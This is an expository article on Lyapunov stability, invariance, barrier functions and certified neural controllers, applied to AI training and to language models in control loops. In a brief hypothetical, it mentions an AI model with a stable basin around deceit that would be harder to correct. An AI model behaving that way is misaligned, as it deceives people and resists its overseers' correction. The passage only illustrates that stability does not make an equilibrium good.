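# Lyapunov stability, invariance and regions of attraction applied to the training and deployment of AI systems

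## What stability means and what a claim of stability must specify

Stability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how a changing system behaves after a disturbance. Its central definitions come from the thesis that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended at Kharkov in 1892. Few people used his work until the Cold War, when engineers found that his methods worked on aerospace guidance systems whose equations nobody could solve. His definitions and methods are now standard in control theory, the study of how feedback steers a system.

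Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to artificial intelligence. They describe a training run as stable, two chatbots in conversation as having fallen into an attractor, or a well-behaved model as sitting in a "basin" to which it would return after a small disturbance. Most of these descriptions rely on the image of a marble in a bowl. Anyone who knows the marble's position, its law of motion and the location of the rim over which a hard enough push will send it can predict what the marble will do. A statement about an AI system is informative in the same way only if someone has specified the system's state, the rule by which that state changes and the boundary beyond which the system would not return.

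### States, rules and equilibria

The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that, together with the update rule and any inputs, determine how it evolves next. A pendulum's state must include its velocity as well as its angle, because a pendulum hanging at rest and one swinging through the lowest point have the same angle but move differently afterward. For a neural network trained by plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest, the state is the list of weights. For a chatbot whose weights no longer change, the natural choice of state is the text so far.

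In continuous time, the *update rule* gives the state's rate of change, $\dot x = f(x)$, where the dot means the derivative with respect to time. In discrete time, it gives the next state from the present one, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. Training steps, generated words and rounds of retraining are discrete, though continuous equations are often easier to reason about. An *equilibrium*, or fixed point, is a state $x^*$ that the rule leaves unchanged, so $f(x^*) = 0$ in continuous time and $F(x^*) = x^*$ in discrete time.

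One very small system is enough to show most of the theory at work. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, the notes for a course at MIT, uses it as a first example:

$$\dot x = -x + x^3.$$

The right-hand side factors into $-x(1-x)(1+x)$, so the equilibria are 0, 1 and −1. The rate is negative just above 0 and positive just below it, so $x$ returns to 0 from either side. A state slightly below 1 moves away from 1 towards 0, while a state slightly above 1 grows to infinity in finite time. From $x = 2$, this takes about 0.14 units of time. The behaviour around −1 is the mirror image of that around 1.

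The equilibrium $x^* = 0$ is *Lyapunov stable*, meaning that trajectories stay as close to it as required if they start close enough. That is, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\|x(0) - x^*\| < \delta$ implies $\|x(t) - x^*\| < \varepsilon$ for all $t \ge 0$. It is also *asymptotically stable*, meaning that nearby trajectories also converge to it, with $x(t) \to x^*$ as $t \to \infty$.

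Staying close to an equilibrium and converging to it are separate requirements. A frictionless pendulum that starts almost straight down swings forever through the same small angle, so it stays close but never converges. Tedrake gives an example of the reverse, in which a point in the plane drifts onto a circle and moves round it in one direction until it stops at a fixed place. Every start except the exact centre ends at that place. But a point that starts just past it has to go all the way round the circle to get back, however small the initial displacement. The equilibrium is therefore attracting but not Lyapunov stable, and recording only the endpoints would miss the excursion.

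The *region of attraction*, or basin, of an equilibrium $x^*$ is the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to it, $\{x(0) : x(t) \to x^*\}$. In the example, the region of attraction of the equilibrium at 0 is the open interval $(-1, 1)$. An *attractor* is a set $A$ of states such that any trajectory starting close enough to $A$ stays close to it, and its distance from $A$ tends to zero. The set can be a single equilibrium, but it can also be a *limit cycle*, an isolated closed loop of states that the system keeps travelling round, so a system can converge to an attractor without converging to a single state.

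A set $C$ is *forward invariant* if no trajectory leaves it after entering, that is, if $x(0) \in C$ implies $x(t) \in C$ for all $t \ge 0$. In the example, the interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$ is forward invariant because the rate is $-0.5 + 0.125 = -0.375$ at the right-hand end and $0.375$ at the left-hand end, so it points inward at both. The closed interval $[-1, 1]$ is also forward invariant, but trajectories that start at its endpoints stay there, so forward invariance does not imply convergence to 0.

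### Why a decreasing function is enough

For most nonlinear systems nobody can write down a useful formula for the trajectories. Even the simple pendulum leads to elliptic integrals. Lyapunov's *direct method* gets round this. Look for a function $V$ of the state, now known as a *Lyapunov function*, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else nearby, and calculate its rate of change along trajectories by the chain rule:

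$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x).$$

If $\dot V \le 0$ near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. If $\dot V < 0$ at every nearby state other than the equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable. We can calculate $\dot V$ at each state from the rule $f$ without solving the equations.

The proof uses *sublevel sets*, which are sets of the form $\{V \le c\}$. For small $c$, such a set is a small region around the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts inside can't leave, because $V$ would have to rise, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. For convergence, $V$ keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit $L$. If $L$ were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in the set of states where $V$ lies between $L$ and its starting value. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so $V$ falls on it at a rate of at least some $m > 0$. By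 time $V(x(0))/m$, $V$ would have dropped to zero or below, which contradicts $L > 0$. So $L = 0$, and the state converges to the equilibrium.

In the example take $V = x^2/2$. Then

$$\dot V = x\dot x = -x^2 + x^4 = -x^2(1 - x^2),$$

which is negative whenever $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and is not 0. Every start in that interval therefore converges to 0, and since the points ±1 stay put and everything beyond them escapes, the interval is exactly the region of attraction. The same line of algebra gives a speed. Inside $[-0.5, 0.5]$ the factor $1 - x^2$ is at least 0.75, so the distance to 0 shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.75t}$.

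In more than one dimension, a trajectory can start where $V$ is falling and then enter a part of the state space where $V$ rises, so the zone where $\dot V < 0$ is not in general a region of attraction. A bounded sublevel set of $V$ that lies wholly inside this zone is part of a region of attraction, though often a small part.

There is also no general recipe for finding $V$. In mechanics, energy usually works, with some care. Friction reduces a pendulum's energy at a rate proportional to the square of its speed, so $\dot V$ is zero at the top of each swing, even though the pendulum is not at equilibrium. LaSalle's invariance principle covers this case by showing that the trajectory converges to the largest invariant set on which $\dot V = 0$. Because a pendulum cannot stay at the top of a swing, that set contains only equilibria. Justus (2008), in *Ecological and Lyapunov Stability*, argues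 that the method owes much of its success in physics to such conserved or steadily dissipated quantities, which other sciences seldom have. AI systems seldom have them either. One response is to train a neural network to serve as $V$. SciML's software tutorial *Estimating the Region of Attraction* tries this on this same equation, and work on controllers with certified regions of attraction uses the same idea.

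### Staying inside a set

Sometimes a system only needs to stay within a set of acceptable states, without converging to a particular one. A car's exact position in its lane, for example, matters little as long as the car stays on the road. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, connect this to a distinction from computer science between safety (bad things never happen) and liveness (good things eventually happen). Forward invariance of a set is a safety property, and asymptotic stability is a liveness property.

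A Lyapunov function can establish invariance, but at a price, because it makes every smaller sublevel set invariant as well and so forbids harmless movement in the interior. A *barrier function* asks for less. Let $h$ be non-negative exactly on the safe set, so that $h = 0$ on its boundary, and require

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Deep inside the set, where $h$ is large, $h$ may drop quickly. Near the boundary it may drop only slowly, and at the boundary not at all.

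The simplest choice, $\alpha(h) = ah$ with $a > 0$, shows why $h$ stays non-negative. The derivative of $e^{at}h$ is $e^{at}(\dot h + ah)$, which the condition makes non-negative. So $e^{at}h$ never decreases, and $h(x(t)) \ge e^{-at}h(x(0)) \ge 0$. The safety margin can keep shrinking, but no faster than an exponential that never reaches zero. In discrete time, *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the counterpart $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which when repeated gives $h(x_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t h(x_0)$.

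The running example shows how permissive this condition is. Let the safe set be $x \ge 0$, with $h = x$. Then $\dot h = -x + x^3 \ge -x = -h$ in the safe set, so the condition holds. Yet a trajectory that starts at 0.5 approaches the boundary of the safe set for all time without crossing it.

A barrier function gives no information about the size or shape of basins, or about what the state does inside the set, as Sasaki points out in *Lyapunov–Barrier Duality*. When the system has a controller, the existence of a safe action at every state does not guarantee safety, because the controller may not take that action. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes *controlled invariance*, which means that some controller would keep the state inside the set, from *forward invariance*, which means that the controller in use does keep it there.

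### What a steady push does

So far nothing has interfered with the example after the start. Now add a constant *disturbance* $w$, an outside influence that the original rule leaves out:

$$\dot x = -x + x^3 + w.$$

The equilibria are the solutions of $x - x^3 = w$. For small positive $w$ there are still three, with the stable one shifted to the right and the upper unstable one shifted to the left. At $w = 0.3$ they sit at about 0.34 and 0.79, so the system still settles, but at a different point, and the distance from that point to the upper unstable equilibrium is less than half what it was at $w = 0$. As $w$ grows, the two equilibria move closer together. Between 0 and 1 the expression $x - x^3$ peaks at $x = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$, where its value is $2/(3\sqrt3) \approx 0.385$. The two equilibria merge when $w$ reaches this value and disappear when $w$ exceeds it. A state that starts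 at 0 then goes to infinity.

The state may take a long time to diverge. At $w = 0.4$, just past the threshold, it takes about 18 units of time to go from 0 to infinity, and it spends most of that time moving slowly past 0.58, where the equilibrium used to be. An observer who stopped watching after ten units would find $x$ near 0.59, hardly moving, and might reasonably report that it had converged.

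Asymptotic stability of the undisturbed system is thus no promise about the disturbed one. The notion that does cover disturbances is *input-to-state stability*, which Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, traces to a 1989 paper by the control theorist Eduardo Sontag. Informally, whatever the initial state, small inputs must eventually leave the state small. Formally, every trajectory must satisfy a bound of the form

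$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|, t) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{s \le t} |w(s)|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero as time passes and $\gamma$ increases from $\gamma(0) = 0$. The first term is the memory of the starting point and the second is the lasting effect of the disturbance.

The example cannot satisfy this from every start, since a state beyond 1 escapes with no disturbance at all. It does satisfy a local version. For starts in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and disturbances that never exceed 0.375 in size, even if they vary, the state stays in the interval and

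$$|x(t)| \le e^{-0.75t}|x(0)| + \tfrac{4}{3}\sup_{s \le t}|w(s)|.$$

That is a much more useful sentence than "0 is stable", because it puts a number on how much interference the system can take.

A linear system that returns to equilibrium from every start also tolerates small disturbances, but a nonlinear system may not. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example $\dot x = -x + (x^2+1)u$. Without input, this is $\dot x = -x$, which is globally exponentially stable. Yet the input $u(t) = 1/\sqrt{2t+2}$, which decays to zero, drives the state from $\sqrt2$ along the path $\sqrt{2t+2}$, which grows without limit. A constant input of 1 makes the state blow up in finite time. This happens because the input's effect grows with the square of the state, while the restoring pull grows only linearly.

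### Systems that move in steps

For discrete rules the simplest guarantee of convergence is *contraction*. A rule $F$ is a contraction if it brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor $q < 1$:

$$\|F(x) - F(y)\| \le q\,\|x - y\|.$$

If $F$ also maps a closed set into itself, it has exactly one fixed point there, and after $t$ steps the distance to that point is at most $q^t$ times what it was. A discrete relative of the running example comes from moving it forward in jumps of length 1, which turns the rule into $x_{t+1} = x_t + (-x_t + x_t^3) = x_t^3$. On $[-0.5, 0.5]$ the slope of $x^3$ never exceeds 0.75, so the rule is a contraction there with $q = 0.75$. Past 0.577 the slope exceeds 1 and neighbouring states initially move apart, although every start between −1 and 1 still ends at 0. Contraction is sufficient for convergence and by no means necessary. (The length of the jump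 is part of the rule, incidentally. Near 0 a jump of length $s$ multiplies the state by about $1 - s$, so jumps longer than 2 make the same equilibrium unstable.)

For a linear rule $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ there is an exact test. Trajectories converge to zero from every start if and only if the *spectral radius* of $A$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. It is a test of where trajectories end up, and it can be badly misleading about what happens on the way. Take

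$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which sounds as though the state should halve at each step. Start at $(0, 1)$, though, and the next states are $(10, 0.5)$, $(10, 0.25)$, $(7.5, 0.125)$ and $(5, 0.0625)$. The state grows tenfold at once and needs eight steps to get back below its original size. In general

$$A^t = 0.5^t\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 20t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

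so the halving does win in the end, but only after the factor $20t$ has had its turn. This matrix is not a contraction in ordinary distance. It is one, with $q = 0.75$, if distance counts the second coordinate forty times as heavily as the first, which is a reminder that "closer" depends on a choice of ruler.

Temporary growth of this kind is harmless in an undisturbed linear system. But real systems are usually linear only near an equilibrium, and tenfold growth can carry the state out of the region of attraction before it decays. The system also amplifies disturbances. A constant disturbance of 0.01 applied to the second coordinate displaces the first by 0.4.

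### Persistence, robustness and attraction

Ecologists argued at length about the word "stability" before AI researchers took it up. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, counted 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts in ecology and judged the general term "so ambiguous as to be useless". They recommended naming the particular property instead and stating the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time.

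Most confusion about the stability of AI systems comes from mixing up three properties. *Persistence* means that the system does not change, *robustness* means that small changes do little harm, and *attraction* means that the system returns after a disturbance. The weights of a deployed model that nobody is training persist because nothing changes them. The model may also be robust, if slightly altered weights give nearly the same answers. But there is no attraction. The weights follow $\dot x = 0$, so every state is an equilibrium, and weights that are disturbed do not return. Only a further process, such as more training, could bring them back, and the claim of attraction would then be about that process.

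Evidence for one property is therefore weak evidence for another. A long record of unchanged behaviour shows only that the behaviour persisted under the disturbances that occurred, and there may have been none. To show attraction, an experimenter has to displace the state, remove the disturbance, and observe the state return.

A claim of stability must also specify what the disturbance changes. Lyapunov's definitions concern a displaced state under a fixed rule. Justus objects to using them to define ecological stability because a drought alters birth rates and the interactions between species as well as the number of animals, and a community that would recover from any change in numbers may collapse when those parameters shift slightly. Jen, in *Stable or Robust*, a Santa Fe Institute paper, likewise reserves "robustness" for the persistence of a feature under kinds of disturbance that stability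 theory does not treat. Fine-tuning a model or connecting it to new tools is closer to changing the rule than to displacing the state.

Changing the rule can have a mild effect, or it can change which equilibria exist and whether they are stable. If the example becomes $\dot x = -x + ax^3$ and $a$ is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, every start with $|x| < \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$ still converges to 0. Tedrake describes a less mild case, a model of a single neuron with a feedback connection to itself, $\dot x = -x + \tanh(kx)$, where $k$ is the strength of the connection. Up to $k = 1$, the only equilibrium is 0, and it attracts every start. Above $k = 1$, 0 becomes unstable and two new stable equilibria appear, one on each side of it. Displacing the state at $k = 0.9$ would not reveal this change, because the state would converge back to 0 from any displacement.

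Stability at a point also does not determine how large the basin is. The usual local test uses the slope of $f$ at the equilibrium, which is −1 in the running example. Replacing $x^3$ with $10{,}000x^3$ leaves the slope at −1, so the equilibrium still passes the test, but the basin shrinks from $(-1, 1)$ to $(-0.01, 0.01)$.

Stability in any of these senses does not imply that an equilibrium is good. In models of animals that need a minimum number of companions to breed, extinction is an asymptotically stable equilibrium with its own basin. The same mathematics would apply to an AI model that reliably returned to honesty and to one that reliably returned to deceit, and a wide basin around deceit would make it harder to correct. Showing that the system ought to be at the attractor requires a separate argument.

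### Four questions to put to a claim

A claim that an AI system is stable, or that it has a basin, has definite content once it answers four questions.

1. What is the state? "The model" could mean its weights, its internal activations, the text of a conversation or the model together with its users, and a system can be stable in one of these and not in another.
2. What rule moves it? If nothing moves the state, as with frozen weights, there can be persistence but no return. If the rule itself changes during the period in question, a result for the old rule may not carry over.
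3. Which starting points and disturbances are covered? For the running example the answer could be "starts between −1 and 1, with no disturbance" or "starts between −0.5 and 0.5, with disturbances up to 0.375". Those are different guarantees, and neither follows from the bare word "stable".
4. What has somebody proved or measured? A proof covers every state and disturbance in its assumptions, and is only as good as the match between those assumptions and the real system. A measurement concerns the real system but covers a limited number of starts over a limited time, which leaves room for slow escapes like the one at $w = 0.4$.

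## Neural-network controllers with certified regions of attraction

Stability theory applies to AI literally when a neural network steers a machine with known equations. The state $x$ is a short list of physical quantities, such as a pendulum's angle and angular speed. If the machine follows $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the motor command, and the network computes $u = \pi(x)$, then the combined system, which engineers call the *closed loop*, follows $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$. To show that the closed loop returns to its target, engineers need a Lyapunov function, and many now train a second neural network to serve as one.

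### The learn-and-verify loop

The method goes back to Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, who trained the controller and the candidate function $V$ together. The controller starts as a linear quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller computed from the equations of motion near the equilibrium. $V$ starts with random weights. Gradient descent then adjusts both to reduce the *Lyapunov risk*, an average over $N$ sampled states:

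$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max(0,-V(x_i)) + \max(0,\dot V(x_i))\Big) + V(0)^2.$$

A risk of zero means that $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and neither negative nor rising at any sampled state, but $V$ could still be negative or rising at states between the samples.

A second program, the *falsifier*, searches for any state outside a small ball around the equilibrium where $V \le 0$ or $\dot V \ge 0$. Chang and colleagues used dReal, a solver for constraints over real numbers. If dReal returns such a state, the state is added to the training set and training resumes. If dReal reports that no such state exists, the report is a proof, because the solver's numerical tolerance cannot make it miss a real violation. The tolerance can make it return a state that does not quite violate the condition, but this only adds an unnecessary training example.

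A program can check infinitely many states because it bounds $\dot V$ on whole boxes of states at once. In the earlier example, $\dot x = -x + x^3$ with $V = x^2/2$, so $\dot V = -x^2 + x^4$. Between 0.1 and 0.5, $x^2$ is at least 0.01 and $x^4$ is at most 0.0625, so $\dot V$ is at most 0.0525, which is too loose a bound to settle the sign. Splitting the interval at 0.3 gives upper bounds of −0.0019 on the left part and −0.0275 on the right, which proves that $\dot V$ is negative for every state from 0.1 to 0.5. The neural-network verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method with tighter, sloping bounds, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

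The same bound fails next to the equilibrium. On an interval from 0 to $a$ it is $a^4$, which is positive however small $a$ is. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood, so the proof shows that trajectories reach the neighbourhood, not that they converge to the equilibrium. How much this matters depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) leave out a sublevel set $\{V \le c_1\}$ instead of a rectangle. They can then prove that every trajectory from the larger set $\{V \le c_2\}$ enters the small one in finite time and stays there.

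### Why a sublevel set is a certified inner estimate

Suppose that a verifier has proved the decrease condition throughout a box $B$. As before, this does not make the box part of a region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave it while $V$ is still falling. In discrete time the state can also jump over the boundary in a single step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, deal with both problems. They define

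$$S = \{x \in B : V(x) < \rho\}$$

and have the verifier prove, for every state in $S$, that the next state lies in $B$ and that

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The next state then also has $V < \rho$, so it lies in $S$, and $S$ is forward invariant. Repeating the step gives $V(x_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(x_0)$, which tends to zero, and the equilibrium is the only state in $S$ where $V$ is zero. Every trajectory that starts in $S$ therefore converges to it.

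$S$ is an *inner* estimate, meaning that it lies inside the true region of attraction, which may be much larger. Yang and colleagues give the example of a point in the plane that moves by $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t$, with $V(x) = \|x\|^2$ and a square box of side 2. Earlier methods certified the largest sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside the box, which here is a disc of area 3.14. The new condition certifies the whole square, of area 4, while the true region is the entire plane. A trajectory that starts outside a certified set may well converge, but the certificate gives no information about it.

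### From pendulums to quadrotors

Chang and colleagues proved their conditions for an inverted pendulum at all states within distance 6 of the upright position. A polynomial Lyapunov function had given an ellipse measuring 1.75 by 1.2. They also tested a vehicle following a circular path, a two-link robot and a ducted fan with six state variables, and reported regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear controllers. For the robot and the fan, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. They note that their controllers were almost always linear in practice, so the neural network contributed mostly through $V$.

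The convergence guarantee was also incomplete. According to the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, the controller did not necessarily output the command that holds the machine still at the target. Without that command, the target is not an equilibrium. A falsifier that skips a ball around the target cannot detect this problem. Yang and colleagues avoid it by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere and adding the correct holding command.

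Later work mostly tried to handle more state variables. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) replaced dReal with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, and applied it to quadrotors (drones with four rotors) as well as a pendulum. Yang and colleagues run their slow verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. During training, they search for counterexamples by following gradients, which is fast but can miss some.

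This saving let them certify controllers that do not receive the full state. In one test, the controller receives a pendulum's angle but not its speed, and another network, the *observer*, estimates the rest of the state. The closed loop's state must then include both the physical quantities and the estimation errors. Their largest example, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane with six lidar distance readings, has eight dimensions and took 8.9 hours to verify. The guarantee covers a wrong initial estimate but not noisy sensors.

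In the 2025 experiments of Li and colleagues, the evidence is weaker for systems with more dimensions. Each volume below is in the units of that system's own state, so volumes cannot be compared across rows.

| System | State variables | Largest earlier volume | New volume | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof, in under 4 seconds |
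| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof, in 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Gradient search found no counterexample |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | A million simulated trajectories converged |

For the six-dimensional quadrotor, they proved that one set is forward invariant, but not that trajectories in it converge. The invariance proof took 58 hours. In twelve dimensions, longer searches often still found states where $V$ failed to decrease. The simulated trajectories converged, so the controller may be fine, but $V$ does not certify it. For the cart, too, every run passed the simulation test after the first stage of training, but none passed verification.

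Later work has not removed the limit. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) again tests a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, with two state variables each. It builds $V$ to be positive by design, so only the decrease condition needs verifying. On the pendulum, the best network certified an average area of 821, against 324 for a plain quadratic function. On the vehicle, the quadratic function certified the larger area, 56 against 24. These areas also depend heavily on the machine. The pendulum's motor is about eight times as strong as the greatest torque gravity exerts on it, while Yang and colleagues certified a pendulum whose motor supplies only a third of gravity's greatest torque, too little to lift it directly.

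### Statistical certificates

When a proof is not feasible, one can instead estimate the worst case from samples. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, run many noisy searches for states where $\dot V$ is as large as possible. They group the results into blocks, keep the maximum of each block, and fit a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under their assumptions, this distribution has a finite upper endpoint equal to the maximum of $\dot V$ on the set being checked. They accept the set if an upper confidence limit for that endpoint is below zero.

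On a two-dimensional oscillator whose true region of attraction is known, a conventional proof covered 95% of the area. SCORE, at 99% confidence, accepted 83% with the same $V$ and 37% with a simpler $V$ of its own. Its main result is on a system with 500 state variables, which it checked within a ten-minute limit. The competing methods reached only between 2 and 20 variables under the same limit. But the 500-variable system is linear, so its eigenvalues are enough to prove that it converges from every starting point. The test shows that the calculation is feasible at that size, but not how well it would work on a large nonlinear system, where it would be needed.

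A statistical certificate does not prove a claim about every state. The 99% is confidence in an estimated maximum, not the share of initial states that converge, and it holds only if the searches sampled the set as the theory assumes. If $\dot V$ is positive only in a narrow pocket that no search enters, the recorded maxima will not reflect the pocket, and the fitted distribution can still look excellent. Zanotta and colleagues call the certificate conditional because a finite run cannot in general confirm that the sampling was adequate.

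### What the proofs need

Every proof so far relies on known dynamics, because the verifier computes $\dot V$ from $f$. If $f$ is wrong, the proof does not apply to the real machine. Engineers can loosen this requirement a little. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) looks for a region of attraction that holds for a whole range of the machine's parameters, and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) designs a controller from measurements and obtains a dReal proof for a magnetically levitated iron ball with three state variables. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns the equations themselves, in a form whose region of attraction is known exactly. That region is exact for the learned equations, but it applies to the real system only as far as the equations match it.

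The state must also have few dimensions. Halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve, and a language model has billions of weights. Finally, somebody has to define the target. "Upright and motionless" is a point with known coordinates, at which $V$ must be zero, but nobody can give such coordinates for "honest" or "helpful". The AI systems in the following sections fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and often all of them.

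### A language model that issues commands to a plant

Some engineers now put a language model inside a physical control loop, which brings in a component whose behaviour no equation describes. The usual design keeps it away from the motors. In the framework that Du and Chan (2026) set out in their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, the model acts as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes it sets parameters $\theta$, such as a target temperature or a speed limit, and a fast conventional controller works with those values until the next update. Du and Chan split the model's output into an ideal value and an error,

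$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta,$$

and assume a limit on how often the error is large: $P(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$. If the fast controller's command changes by at most $L$ times any change in $\theta$, an error of size $\varepsilon$ disturbs the command by at most $L\varepsilon$. To the plant, a hallucination is then an ordinary bounded disturbance.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues contains a theorem that shows what such a bound is worth. Suppose that a disturbance can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ at each step:

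$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) + \nu.$$

Repeating this gives $V(x_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(x_0) + \nu/\kappa$. The state ends up near the equilibrium instead of converging to it, and it never leaves the certified set $\{V < \rho\}$ as long as $\nu/\kappa$ is less than $\rho$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the amount $\nu$ added at each step can be up to a tenth of $\rho$. Du and Chan use input-to-state stability to reach the analogous conclusion for language models. In their result, the plant settles within a distance that grows with the model's error and with the time between its updates. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the assumptions would have to be established for each real system.

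Nobody can generally establish the assumed bound on $\delta$. Language models can be confident when they are wrong, so their error rate cannot be inferred from their output probabilities, and Du and Chan name a usable bound as the field's most important open theoretical problem. Even a good probabilistic bound can allow frequent violations. A model that issues one command a minute, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each time of exceeding the limit, will exceed it about 1.4 times a day on average. The subtraction $\theta - \theta^*$ makes sense when the model sets a temperature, but not when it chooses between operating modes, because a wrong mode is not a small distance from the right one.

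Without a bound on $\nu$, the inequality no longer limits the state. A single bad command might push the plant out of its region of attraction, after which correct commands may not bring it back. Some guarantees still hold because they don't depend on the model. If the model only writes control code in advance, engineers can verify the code before it runs. If it issues commands live, a barrier filter that overrides unsafe ones can keep the plant inside a safe set whatever the model outputs, though it can't ensure that the plant goes to the right target. This safety guarantee holds provided that the filter's equations are correct and a safe command is always available.

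## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Engineers choose the rule that updates a neural network's weights during training, so they know the dynamics exactly, as they do for a model pendulum. The network has far too many weights for the verifiers that certify small controllers, but the *loss* $L(w)$ is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. It measures the network's error on its training data as a function of the weights $w$.

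The loss works perfectly in this role when the steps are infinitely small. Gradient descent then becomes *gradient flow*, $\dot w = -\nabla L(w)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\dot L = \nabla L(w)\cdot \dot w = -\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 \le 0.$$

The loss never rises, and it falls wherever the gradient is not zero. If $w^*$ is a minimum with no other zero-gradient points nearby, then $L(w) - L(w^*)$ is a Lyapunov function and $w^*$ is asymptotically stable. Large networks often have valleys of equally good weights instead of isolated minima, so a displaced network may settle at a different point in the same valley. The argument also holds only if every update lowers the same loss, which can fail when several learners each descend their own loss.

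### The threshold at 2/η

Real training takes steps of finite size,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the *step size*, or learning rate. Take a single weight and the quadratic loss $L = \tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda > 0$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t.$$

The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $\lambda$ must be below $2/\eta$. At $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold is 200. With $\lambda = 190$ the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer each time, and after 20 steps the error is 12% of its initial size. With $\lambda = 210$ the factor is −1.1, and the error grows 6.7-fold in 20 steps. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls by 19% per step in the first case and rises by 21% per step in the second.

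With many weights, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, and the error along each of its eigenvectors follows the same formula, with that eigenvector's eigenvalue as $\lambda$. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether descent converges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1. With a step size of 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and the weights converge. With a step size of 0.11, the threshold falls to 18.2, and the weights converge in the flat direction but diverge in the steep one.

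For losses that are not quadratic, a classical result called the descent lemma gives a similar guarantee. If the sharpness never exceeds $\ell$, then

$$L(w_{t+1}) \le L(w_t) - \frac{\eta(2-\eta\ell)}{2}\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2.$$

As long as $\ell$ is below $2/\eta$, the loss falls at every step and remains a Lyapunov function. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent assume such a bound.

### Training at the threshold

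Cohen and colleagues measured whether neural networks satisfy that assumption. They used *full-batch* training, where every step uses the whole training set, so the updates contain no randomness. One network with two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. At $\eta = 0.01$ its sharpness climbed to 200. They call this tendency to rise *progressive sharpening*. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic formula predicts. At first the oscillation was too small to affect the loss, but the loss jumped about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 200.

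But training did not diverge. The loss came back down and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions and two loss functions. They also found it in a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, when they trained one on a small body of text.

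One experiment gives good evidence that the step size sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. After a network had reached the edge of stability at $\eta = 2/200$, the step size was cut to $2/300$. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

A small enough step size avoids the edge of stability, but training then takes many more steps. When an image network called VGG was trained by a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a step size of less than 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a step size of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

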